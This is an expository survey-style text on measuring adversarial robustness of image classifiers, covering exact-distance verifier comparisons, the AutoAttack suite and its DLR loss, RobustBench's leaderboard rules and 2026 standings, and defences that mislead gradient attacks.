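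### Ten images in 2017

Carlini, Katz and colleagues had already compared an attack with exact distances on ten MNIST images in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). They used a network with three layers of 24 units and an adversarially trained copy of it. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on each image for each of the nine wrong classes. This attack minimises the distance plus a penalty for not yet reaching the target class. They then ran a binary search with Reluplex, a complete verifier, to look for a closer error.

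Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the standard network and 81 of the 90 on the adversarially trained one. On both networks, the average gap between the attack's ℓ∞ distance and the exact one was about 11.6%, but in many instances the exact distance was 30% or 40% shorter because gradient descent had stopped at a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the nearest error, the attack found that error, but random first moves did not help much.

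The failures were also correlated across target classes, so aiming at all nine wrong classes gives an attacker fewer than nine independent chances. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact distances were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's. For most targets, gradient descent had initially led away from the nearest error.

### The 2023 comparison

Marro and Lombardi used 2,241 test images from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10. They chose three architectures for each dataset and trained each in three ways: normally, adversarially with PGD, and adversarially with pruning and a penalty that discourages ReLUs from switching. The networks had between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters. They measured all distances in the ℓ∞ norm.

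The pool of attacks consisted of:

- PGD, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start
- the fast gradient method, which takes a single gradient step
- the Carlini–Wagner attack
- DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest estimated class boundary
- the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified input and follows the boundary towards the original image
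- uniform random noise

PGD, BIM, the fast gradient method and the noise attack need a perturbation budget, so Marro and Lombardi ran them at a series of shrinking budgets and then refined the result by binary search. For each image, they kept the closest adversarial example found by the seven attacks. They computed the exact distance with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, with a limit of two hours per image in the main run.

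With the "strong" attack settings, the pool's mean distance exceeded the exact distance by 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10, averaged over nine networks per dataset. The table gives the excess for each network.

| Architecture | Parameters | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial, with ReLU penalty and pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 79,510 | 1.51% | 2.48% | 2.14% |
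| MNIST B | 2,674 | 3.38% | 4.34% | 4.80% |
| MNIST C | 3,098 | 4.52% | 8.76% | 4.84% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 1.62% | 4.42% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 1.44% | 3.17% | 1.38% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 2.11% | 3.10% | 2.35% |

Ordinary adversarial training increased the excess for all six architectures and roughly doubled it on average. Researchers mostly run attack suites on adversarially trained networks, so the column for those networks is the most relevant.

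Marro and Lombardi also fitted a straight line to predict the exact distance from the pool's distance. The average R² was 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10, where 1 means perfect prediction. A suite can have a high R² without being tight, because if every distance it found were 10% too long, R² would be exactly 1, but the suite would still miss every image whose true distance was just below the budget. On the adversarially trained MNIST C network, R² was 0.981 even though the distances were 8.76% too long.

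Because the excess is predictable, Marro and Lombardi could correct for it by fitting a line intended to lie above the true distance for only 1% of images. On held-out images, the actual share was between 0.91% and 1.22% for every network under the strong settings. The corrected distance is only an estimate, since nobody has found an adversarial example that close to the image. Fitting the line also requires exact distances for a sample of images on the same network, which the solver cannot compute if the network is too large.

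### Which attacks mattered

To measure each attack's contribution, Marro and Lombardi ran it alone and also ran the pool without it. For the strong settings, the table shows how much the distances found in each case exceeded the exact distances.

| Attack | MNIST, alone | MNIST, pool without it | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, pool without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 10.90% | 4.35% | 19.97% | 2.21% |
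| PGD | 10.98% | 4.26% | 19.36% | 2.50% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.52% | 4.65% | 10.67% | 3.83% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.50% | 6.76% | 508.66% | 2.54% |
| DeepFool | 21.59% | 4.33% | 6.11% | 4.02% |
| Fast gradient | 44.43% | 4.09% | 31.80% | 2.21% |
| Uniform noise | 414.47% | 4.09% | 1,206.79% | 2.21% |
| All seven | 4.09% | – | 2.21% | – |

On MNIST, BIM was the best single attack, but removing it from the suite hardly changed the result because PGD finds much the same errors. Brendel–Bethge ranked fourth alone, yet removing it worsened the result most. It approaches the boundary from the misclassified side, so it probably reaches errors that attacks starting at the original image do not. The fast gradient method and random noise added nothing measurable on either dataset.

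Marro and Lombardi conclude that consistency, measured by R², depends more on which attacks are used than on how many. On CIFAR-10 under the strong settings, DeepFool alone had an R² of 0.989, while BIM, Brendel–Bethge and Carlini–Wagner together reached only 0.935. Similarly, on MNIST the best three attacks came within 4.71% of the exact distances, and adding the other four reduced the excess only to 4.09%.

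More computation didn't reliably help. The "balanced" settings, which used far fewer steps than the "strong" ones, gave an excess of 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10, where they did slightly better than the strong settings. On CIFAR-10, the strong version of Brendel–Bethge took 5,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001, and the balanced version took 200 steps with a rate of 0.001. The balanced version's distances were 51% too long on average, compared with 509% for the strong version, probably because the strong version's smaller steps did not carry it far enough. The balanced attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, whereas the whole study, including the solver, took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

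The results are available as the UG100 dataset, which contains the adversarial examples and distances from all seven attacks and MIPVerify, along with the solver's bounds and running times (Marro and Lombardi, 2022, *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*). Researchers can run a new attack on the same images and compare its distances with the exact ones without rerunning the solver.

### How many errors a 4% excess hides

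If a suite's distances are all too long by a fraction r, then D = (1 + r) · d, and the suite misses the images for which

ε / (1 + r) < d ≤ ε

With r = 4% and ε = 0.1, the suite misses images with true distances between about 0.096 and 0.1. How many there are depends on the network. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, the suite misses 1.9% of the test set. If half of all images have distances spread evenly between 0.09 and 0.11, it misses 9.6%. If no image has a distance between 0.096 and 0.1, it misses none.

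In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used complete verifiers to estimate the distances for correctly classified images. For 11 of 12 widely used MNIST networks, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the distances follow a bell curve. The table shows the effect of a 4% excess for an invented network with log-normal distances, with a median of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm.

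| Budget ε | Worst-case error | Missed, as a share of all images | Missed, as a share of vulnerable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.8% | 0.16% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 0.3 | 98.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The suite's error rate is furthest from the true rate at the middle budgets, where many images have exact distances close to the budget. At the smallest budget, the suite's error rate is nearly right in absolute terms, but the suite misses a fifth of the vulnerable images because most of them are only just vulnerable.

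The distributions for most of the adversarially trained networks that Bosman and colleagues tested were not log-normal. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, complete verification required too much computation to produce dependable distributions. An evaluator can still roughly estimate the effect on the error rate from the distances the attacks find. If every distance is 4% too long, the images missed at ε = 0.1 are exactly those with measured distances between 0.1 and 0.104. If few images fall in that range, the excess hardly changes the error rate.

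The calculation assumes that all images have the same excess. The mean excess would also be 4% if nine images in ten had exact distances and the tenth had a distance 40% too long. At ε = 0.1, the suite could then miss images with true distances as low as 0.071, though only a tenth of the images in that range. Marro and Lombardi report averages that are consistent with both cases. They also report that the excess was below 1/255, one brightness step, for 79.81% of MNIST images and 98.40% of CIFAR-10 images, but one step is half of the 2/255 budget they used to train their CIFAR-10 networks.

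### How far the result carries

The networks had to be small enough for the solver, and most had a single hidden layer. The best CIFAR-10 network classified only 55.81% of unaltered images correctly, and the worst only 32.27%. Marro and Lombardi define distance as the smallest change that alters the network's answer, even if that answer was already wrong. They describe excluding images only when the solver failed, so more than half of the CIFAR-10 distances probably belong to images the network already misclassified. Those images count as errors at every budget, so an attack's accuracy in measuring their distances does not affect the worst-case error.

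The comparison also excludes images for which the solver did not prove its distance was the shortest, on average 11.95% on MNIST and 16.30% on CIFAR-10. These images may be harder for attacks too. If the pool's distances were 20% too long on them, the overall excess would be about 6% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10, assuming similar distances in both groups. The excluded share varied widely between networks. For the normally trained CIFAR-10 B network, the solver proved only 56.32% of the distances, so the excess of 1.44% covers little more than half of the images. For the three CIFAR-10 C networks, it proved all of them, and the excess was between 2.11% and 3.10%, close to the others. This is mildly reassuring, although these were also the smallest networks.

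None of the 18 networks was designed to resist attacks without being robust. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a collection of tests for verifiers, contains networks trained to have known errors that common attacks do not find. An attack pool could measure distances on ordinary networks to within a few per cent and still miss those errors.

### AutoAttack's distances on deeper networks

Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) found much larger gaps for AutoAttack in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*. They used the first 40 correctly classified test images for each of three MNIST networks, 120 cases in all. They ran AutoAttack with default settings in a binary search over budgets from 0 to 0.3, then used their own solver to look for closer errors.

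The solver starts from a relaxed problem and adds up how far each ReLU's output is from its correct value. This total, called the sum of infeasibilities, is zero only for an input that the real network would misclassify. To reduce the total, the solver picks a ReLU at random and tries switching it between on and off. It sometimes accepts a change that increases the total, which lets it leave a local minimum. Running this procedure inside a branching search makes the method a complete verifier.

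Each time the solver found an error, Wu and colleagues reduced the budget by 2% and tried again, until the solver proved that no closer error existed or 30 minutes had passed. This shortened AutoAttack's distance in 53.3% of the cases, by 26.3% on average and by up to 58%. These percentages are relative to AutoAttack's distance, whereas Marro and Lombardi's are relative to the exact one. A 26.3% reduction means that AutoAttack's distance was at least 35.7% longer than the exact one. If AutoAttack was exact in all the other cases, the average reduction across all cases was about 14%. The true figure may be higher, because the solver searched only for the wrong class that AutoAttack had last reached and sometimes ran out of time.

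The networks probably account for some of the difference. They had two, four or six hidden layers of 256 units, or roughly 270,000 to 530,000 parameters, and the gradient is more likely to be misleading in deeper networks. But Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The solver shortened that attack's distances more often than AutoAttack's, in 85.2% of cases, but by a median of only 6%, compared with 22% for AutoAttack, and by at most 14%. This older, single attack avoided the largest errors on the same networks, so depth cannot be the main reason for them.

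The binary search is a more likely cause. AutoAttack looks for any error within a given budget, and when it fails at one budget, the search rules out all smaller ones. If the nearest error is at 0.1 and AutoAttack fails at the first budget, 0.15, the reported distance will be at least 50% too long. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the distance directly, so it does not depend on this search. Marro and Lombardi's pool included that attack as well as DeepFool and Brendel–Bethge, which also look for the nearest error directly, so a mistake in one budget search could affect the pool's result only if none of the other attacks found a closer error.

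The large gaps are nevertheless real failures of AutoAttack. The binary search stopped when the smallest successful budget was within 0.001 of one that had failed. If the search gave a distance of 0.1 and the solver then found an error at 0.078, AutoAttack had failed at a budget of about 0.099 on an image that was vulnerable at that budget. But the search selected the budgets at which these failures occurred, and they differ from image to image, so the experiment does not measure the share of vulnerable images that AutoAttack would miss at one budget fixed for the whole test set.

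## AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Researchers usually run AutoAttack at one fixed budget, whereas Wu and colleagues used it to search for the nearest error. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* as a test that anyone could run on a new defence without adjusting any settings. They found that even papers that tried to follow existing evaluation guidelines could overestimate robustness, and they blamed the need to retune the attacks for every defence. AutoAttack consists of two versions of PGD, FAB, which looks for the nearest class boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

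### A step size that adjusts itself

The result of ordinary PGD depends heavily on the step size the user chooses. Auto-PGD (APGD) needs only the number of steps. Its first step is 2ε, the full width of the range allowed for each pixel value, so it takes every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to one end of its range. Each later move combines three quarters of the new gradient step with one quarter of the previous move.

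APGD decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve its step size. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since, which helps to break the cycles that trap PGD with a fixed step. After each halving, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. The long first stretch lets the attack explore the whole perturbation set, and the shorter ones refine the best image it has found. With a budget of 8/255, seven halvings reduce the step from 16 brightness levels to an eighth of a level.

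Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The average gain was modest, with accuracy at 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that most often came first. Replacing cross-entropy with a new loss made a much larger difference, reducing average accuracy under APGD to 48.53%.

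### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

The new loss is the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR ("logits" is another word for the class scores). Let z_k be the score of class k, y the true class, and s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ the three highest scores. Then

DLR = ( max z_k over wrong classes k − z_y ) / ( s₁ − s₃ )

The numerator of DLR is the largest margin, and the denominator is positive unless the top three scores are tied. Without such a tie, DLR therefore has the same sign as the largest margin and keeps its guarantee under an exact search. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio doesn't change. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change it either.

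Suppose the true class scores 12 and the next two classes score 10 and 7. DLR is then −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4, and doesn't change the network's answer for any image. But the probability of the second class falls to about e^−200, so the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and an attack that follows it stops moving. The rescaled network therefore looks far more robust under PGD with cross-entropy, although its worst-case error is the same.

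This happened with a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon's group. Its accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images and fell only to 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Croce and Hein found that dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD with cross-entropy effective again. DLR needed no such correction, and accuracy fell to 44.50%. A network from Pang's group had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR.

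The plain margin also avoids vanishing probabilities. Multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't change the signs of its gradient, so rescaling would affect an ℓ∞ attack only if the factor were extreme enough to push values outside the range of the number format. Croce and Hein still found DLR more dependable. Accuracy under attack with the plain margin was up to 21 points higher than with DLR and never more than 5 points lower. DLR's denominator may explain this. For a given margin, the loss is higher when the third class is far behind, so the attack concentrates on one rival to the true class. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, however, the plain margin caused slightly more images to be misclassified than DLR did.

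For an attack aimed at a chosen class t, the loss becomes

targeted DLR = ( z_t − z_y ) / ( s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2 )

The original denominator would fail when the true class has the highest score and the target class has the third highest, because the ratio would then be constant at −1 and its gradient would be zero. Averaging the third- and fourth-highest scores avoids this, but the loss then needs at least four classes.

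AutoAttack aims this attack at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, so this attack alone would find the true worst-case error if it found the maximum for each. On ImageNet it leaves out 990 of the 999 wrong classes. A network by Kim and Wang had 48.41% accuracy under untargeted DLR with five random starts, but 35.93% under the targeted version. The first release of AutoAttack used the untargeted attacks. Croce and Hein switched to targeted ones in August 2020, according to the code's documentation, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020).

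### Four attacks in sequence

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the suite counts the attack as a success if that change is within the budget. The targeted version treats the boundary between the true class and one wrong class as flat near the current image and uses this approximation to move towards the boundary. FAB needs the gradients of the scores, but Croce and Hein had found it effective on some networks whose gradients mislead PGD. Square Attack uses random search to change square patches of the image and keeps the changes that improve the attacker's loss, which it computes from the scores alone.

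The last column of the table shows each attack's largest shortfall on any of the 49 deterministic networks in the 2020 evaluation. The shortfall is the accuracy under that attack minus the accuracy under the best of the four attacks on the same network, in points.

| Part | Settings | Misses it should prevent | Largest shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps | Those due to a badly chosen step size | 89.5 |
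| APGD, targeted DLR | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | Those due to very large scores or to pursuing the wrong class | 11.9 |
| FAB, targeted | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | Those where maximising a loss leads away from a nearby error | 58.8 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | Those due to zero or misleading gradients | 88.5 |

Three of the four attacks each failed almost completely on at least one network, but all three never failed on the same one. The cross-entropy attack had the worst failure but remains in the suite, partly because it did best against randomised defences. Against these defences, lowering the network's confidence in the true class helps even before the prediction changes.

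AutoAttack runs its four attacks in the order shown in the table. To save computation, it runs each attack only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier ones. It reports the share of images labeled correctly under all four attacks, which equals one minus Goodfellow's bundled error. The order affects the running time but not the result, apart from chance differences between random starts.

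Results for the individual attacks on a network from Carmon's group show roughly how the sequence works. The network classifies 8,969 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy leaves 6,174 of them correctly classified, and targeted DLR then leaves at most 5,954. All four attacks together leave 5,953, so FAB and Square Attack fool the network on at most one more image. They still account for much of the computation, since each surviving image takes 900 steps of FAB and 5,000 Square Attack queries. Croce and colleagues report in *RobustBench* that a full evaluation of a network of this architecture took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor.

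### The first large evaluation

Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of the 49 deterministic networks. The exception was a network from Qin's group, whose original evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 steps each and reached an accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 networks, and by more than 30 for eight of those. Some of the smaller reductions may have other causes, because several papers had tested only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few networks, but those differences can hardly account for a drop of 30 points.

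The new figures also changed the ranking. Zhang and Xu had reported 68.7% for their network, the highest original figure among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255. Under AutoAttack it scored 36.45% and ranked seventeenth, well below the 2017 network from Mądry's group, which scored 44.04%.

Comparing a network's accuracy under all four attacks with its accuracy under the best single attack shows what the combination adds. All of these networks are for CIFAR-10.

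| Network | Best single attack | Accuracy under it | Accuracy under all four | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang, 2019 | FAB | 29.10% | 26.93% | 2.17 |
| Xiao, 2020 | Square Attack | 20.44% | 18.50% | 1.94 |
| Kim and Wang, 2020 | FAB | 35.41% | 34.22% | 1.19 |
| Carmon, 2019 | APGD, targeted DLR | 59.54% | 59.53% | 0.01 |

On the network by Wang and Zhang, FAB missed 217 images that at least one of the other attacks broke, an unusually large difference. The full suite's result was within 0.1 points of its best single attack's on 33 of the 49 networks, and more than one point better on only five. The original papers had overstated the accuracy of those five by more than 20 points each. Using several different attacks therefore helped most on the networks whose accuracy single-attack evaluations had overstated most, where an evaluator would also have had trouble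 guessing the right attack in advance.

Croce and Hein also evaluated nine randomised classifiers, averaging 20 gradient computations for each APGD step. They left out FAB because it returns images very close to a decision boundary, where a small random variation in the classifier can restore the right answer. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for seven of the nine.

### How RobustBench works

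In October 2020, AutoAttack became the standard test for the RobustBench leaderboard. The maintainers run the suite themselves on weights the developers supply. For ImageNet, they use a fixed random sample of 5,000 images. Each entry needs a public paper. A developer can temporarily list a network without sharing its weights, but the maintainers mark that result as unverified and may remove it later.

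RobustBench accepts only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- Their gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero. A network that rounds its input to a few levels, for example, gives gradient attacks nothing to follow, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker.
- They give the same output every time for the same input. Randomness makes gradients noisy and changes the definition of robust accuracy.
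- They do not solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often hinder the standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust. Testing such defences properly requires an adaptive attack, which an expert has to design for each defence, so the process can't be standardised. The researchers concede that the rules may discourage work on the excluded kinds of defence, and say they will relax the rules if reliable standard tests become available.

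The leaderboard also includes results from adaptive attacks. One column gives each model's accuracy under AutoAttack, and another gives its best-known accuracy, which is the lowest found by AutoAttack or any outside evaluation. The leaderboard ranks models by the second column. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the lower one is closer to the true value.

AutoAttack shows where outside attacks are most needed by giving an automatic warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. Random search should rarely succeed where gradients fail, so a larger drop suggests that the gradients are misleading. The rule came from the network by Xiao in the table above. That network uses k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest internal values in each layer and makes the scores jump abruptly as the image changes. FAB didn't break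 any images on this network. Square Attack lowered the accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks, to 18.50%, and using 30 restarts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. The standard suite had therefore missed at least 1,110 of the 10,000 test images.

### The standings in 2026

In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 had 99 entries, including an undefended network for comparison. These were the first seven:

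| Rank | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson 2024, WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | MeanSparse added to no. 1 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Bartoldson 2024, WRN-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | Peng 2023, RaWRN-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | Wang 2023, WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS 2024, two networks combined | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
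| 7 | MeanSparse added to no. 4 | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

If the leaderboard used only AutoAttack's figures, the second entry would be first and the seventh would be third. MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network that removes small deviations of its internal values from their averages. Where the operation removes a deviation, the gradient is zero, which can prevent APGD from finding useful directions. The lower figures come from running both versions of APGD with an approximate gradient. The network still uses the operation to classify the image, but the attacker replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient.

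Another entry, a 2021 defence called Stable Neural ODE, fell further. It adds a block based on a differential equation to a network from Rebuffi's group. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but dropped to 64.20% when an attacker ran APGD on the original network and tried the resulting images on the modified one. AutoAttack had therefore missed at least 708 vulnerable images, about a fifth of those now known.

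All three additions looked like improvements under AutoAttack, and all three now have a lower best-known accuracy than the network they started from:

| Addition | Change according to AutoAttack (points) | Change according to best-known accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on Bartoldson's network | +1.57 | −0.61 |
| MeanSparse on Peng's network | +1.01 | −2.13 |
| Stable Neural ODE on Rebuffi's network | +4.70 | −2.36 |

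These comparisons remove the evidence that the additions helped. They don't prove that the additions made the networks less robust, because an attack designed for the original networks might lower those networks' figures too. The leaderboard marks AutoAttack's result as potentially unreliable for Stable Neural ODE, but not for either MeanSparse network. The warning rule can't detect a fault that makes both Square Attack and the gradient attacks fail.

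Outside evaluations have lowered 16 of the 99 figures. Eleven of the reductions are between 0.01 and 0.13 percentage points and come from developers who ran the MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues alongside AutoAttack. This attack, which targets the margin of each class, broke 1 to 13 more images per network. AutoAttack therefore did not find the true worst-case error of any of these eleven networks, though it came close to the best anyone has achieved.

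The two columns match for the other 83 entries. That may be because stronger attacks failed or because nobody has submitted one, and the leaderboard does not show which. The current *RobustBench* documentation still invites researchers with a better attack to submit their results.

### What a fixed suite can and cannot settle

The main benefit is that results from different groups and years become comparable. The best CIFAR-10 network in the 2020 evaluation had 59.53% accuracy, and the leader in 2026 has 73.71% on the same test images, with the same perturbation budget and the same four attacks. Before AutoAttack, a difference of 14 points between two papers could easily have come from differences in the attacks they used. The suite also means that developers of a defence no longer choose the attacks used to test it. They have an interest in reporting high accuracy and may not know which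 attack would lower it.

The comparison still depends on how well the suite performs on each network. Croce and Hein called the suite a minimal test for new defences, not the ultimate attack, but most researchers treat its result as the standard figure. Salvatore and colleagues used it in March 2026 to measure the robustness of their networks, and noted that stronger attacks might lower the estimates.

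Researchers can also adapt their defences to a fixed test, even unintentionally, and RobustBench gives this on its home page as the reason it welcomes outside attacks. Suppose a group trains two networks that both have a true robust accuracy of 60%, and AutoAttack fails to find existing adversarial examples for 1% of the test images on one and 3% on the other. The group measures 61% and 63%, keeps the second network and publishes its training method. Over many papers, this selection favours methods that make AutoAttack's four attacks less effective as well as methods that make networks more robust.

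Deliberately adapting a defense to the suite can inflate its measured robustness much more. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks whose gradients mislead attacks, though black-box attacks such as Square Attack could still partly break them. Choosing at random among several such networks defeated those attacks as well. The paper estimates that these ensembles come close to the best published accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet while keeping nearly all of their accuracy on unaltered images. RobustBench's ban on randomness would exclude them, but an evaluator who ran the suite outside the leaderboard could mistake the figure for true robustness.

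AutoAttack also doesn't estimate how many vulnerable examples it has missed. Agreement between its component attacks is only weak evidence that it has missed few, for the same reason as its agreement with BETA. AutoAttack does find the true worst-case error on two entries, the undefended network and a 2020 defence called ClusTR, because it reduces the accuracy of both to 0%.

For one other entry, a proof limits how many vulnerable images AutoAttack could have missed. The entry is a small five-layer network that Zhang's group trained for verification, and it ranks 92nd. Its accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack, and a verifier has proved that its worst-case accuracy is at least 32.24%. AutoAttack therefore missed at most 40 of the 10,000 test images, or 3.2% of the vulnerable images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered. But this network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images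 correctly, less than half the leader's figure. The leaderboard lists no proven accuracy for the leading network, so that network's entry establishes only that its worst-case error is at least 26.29%.

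## Defences on which AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples

Adding an attack to a suite helps only if the new attack succeeds on examples where the others fail. Suppose two attacks each miss 10% of the vulnerable examples. If their misses are independent, both attacks fail on 1% of those examples. If they miss the same ones, both fail on 10% and the second attack adds nothing. If every attack of a certain type misses the same 8% of the vulnerable examples, and each misses another 2% at random, then one attack misses 10%, two together miss 8.04% and twenty together still miss 8%.

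A defence that disrupts gradients makes the attacks in AutoAttack fail on the same images, because both versions of APGD and FAB follow gradients of the same network. The overlap was large for the k-winners-take-all network from Xiao's group, which classifies 79.28% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. According to Croce and Hein, its accuracy was 39.99% under APGD with cross-entropy, 32.34% under APGD with targeted DLR and 20.44% under Square Attack, while FAB found no adversarial examples. The full suite left an accuracy of 18.50%. If the attacks had failed independently, it would have left 4.2%, assuming that every image is vulnerable, or 9.5% if the 7.40% of images that survived 30 restarts of Square Attack are all robust.

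Attacks can also share a bad setting. Pang's group trained several networks to disagree with one another and tested the combination with many attacks, including PGD and two close relatives. These three attacks each took ten steps of size ε/10. Ten such steps change a pixel value by at most ε, but the allowed range is 2ε wide, so a run from a random start often could not reach the opposite end of that range. The published accuracy was 48% at ε = 0.01. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tripled the step size, which lowered the accuracy to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and with three restarts to 7%. PGD made little progress on the remaining images, so they switched to the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves toward the original. Repeating this attack a few times lowered the accuracy to 0%.

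### Thirteen published defences

This defence was one of thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues chose from three leading machine-learning conferences to cover a range of ideas. Nearly all the original papers had reported an adaptive attack on their defence. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below the published figures, in most cases to about that of an undefended network.

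AutoAttack's first evaluation covered four of the thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues write that the suite only partly succeeded on two defences that they broke completely. They don't name the two, and only one, the k-winners network, is clear from the published results. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 18.2% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15% under the tailored attack, so neither broke it completely. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0% on the other two defences, both from Pang's group, when they were used without adversarial training.

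The scores of a k-winners network jump when a change to the image alters which internal values are largest. Tramèr and colleagues found many such jumps within image changes of only 0.1%. The network has a gradient between jumps, but that gradient doesn't show how the scores change beyond the next jump.

A function of one variable shows why this misleads an attack. Suppose the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit the attacker moves right, but jumps up by 1.5 at each whole number. The loss rises by 1 per unit overall, but its gradient is −0.5 everywhere except at the jumps. Gradient ascent therefore keeps moving left, gaining 0.5 per unit but losing 1.5 at every whole number it crosses. Averaging the gradient over many points still gives −0.5. Subtracting the loss half a unit to the left from the loss half a unit to the right gives the true trend, a rise of 1. On the k-winners network, switching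 from cross-entropy to DLR helped somewhat but could not solve the problem, because the scores themselves jump.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the average slope over a wide region, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. This takes about two million evaluations per image, compared with 5,000 for Square Attack. The attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from the published 50.0% to 0.16%. The same architecture achieves more than 40% with ordinary adversarial training, so the new layer made the network far less robust. The attack used in training was probably too weak to produce useful examples.

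The 18.50% and the 0.16% come from different architectures, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many images AutoAttack missed. Yao, Bielik and colleagues made a closer comparison in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They ran AutoAttack on the network for which they cite the 0.16% result, and AutoAttack left it with 5.40% accuracy. It missed far more on another k-winners network at a budget of 4/255, where it left 64.91% accuracy and a better attack left 17.70%.

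A detector from Hu's group rejects an image if random noise changes the network's probabilities too much, or if an attack would need too many steps to change the answer. Ordinary photographs usually pass both tests. FAB tends to return adversarial examples just across a class boundary, which fail the noise test, while APGD tends to return ones deep inside the wrong class, which fail the step test. Even if their gradients are accurate, neither attack searches for an image that fools the classifier and passes both tests.

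Tramèr and colleagues made a high-confidence adversarial example with 100 steps of PGD. They then searched along the straight line back to the original image, moving towards the boundary if the step test failed and away from it if the noise test failed. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% under the limits that Hu's group had set, and the defence detected none of the attacked images. When Yao and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 8/255, it left 6.25% accuracy. This failure is much smaller than the one on the k-winners networks, but running APGD and FAB for longer with their usual objectives would not fix it.

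### A smooth front end that hides the gradient

Jumps and detectors are visible in a defence's code, which gives an evaluator some warning. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes a defence that has neither. It places a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier. This front end is differentiable throughout and has a skip connection, which adds the front end's input to its output. Designers normally use skip connections to help gradients pass through a network. Boytsov and colleagues kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained only the front end on adversarial examples, using a very low learning rate and at most one pass through the data.

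An ordinary ResNet-18 classifier with the front end added had 91% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 88% under 50-step PGD with five restarts. Without the front end, accuracy under PGD was 0%. AutoAttack's gradient attacks reduced the combined network's accuracy only to 75%, but Square Attack reduced it to 1%, so the full suite came close to the true worst-case error.

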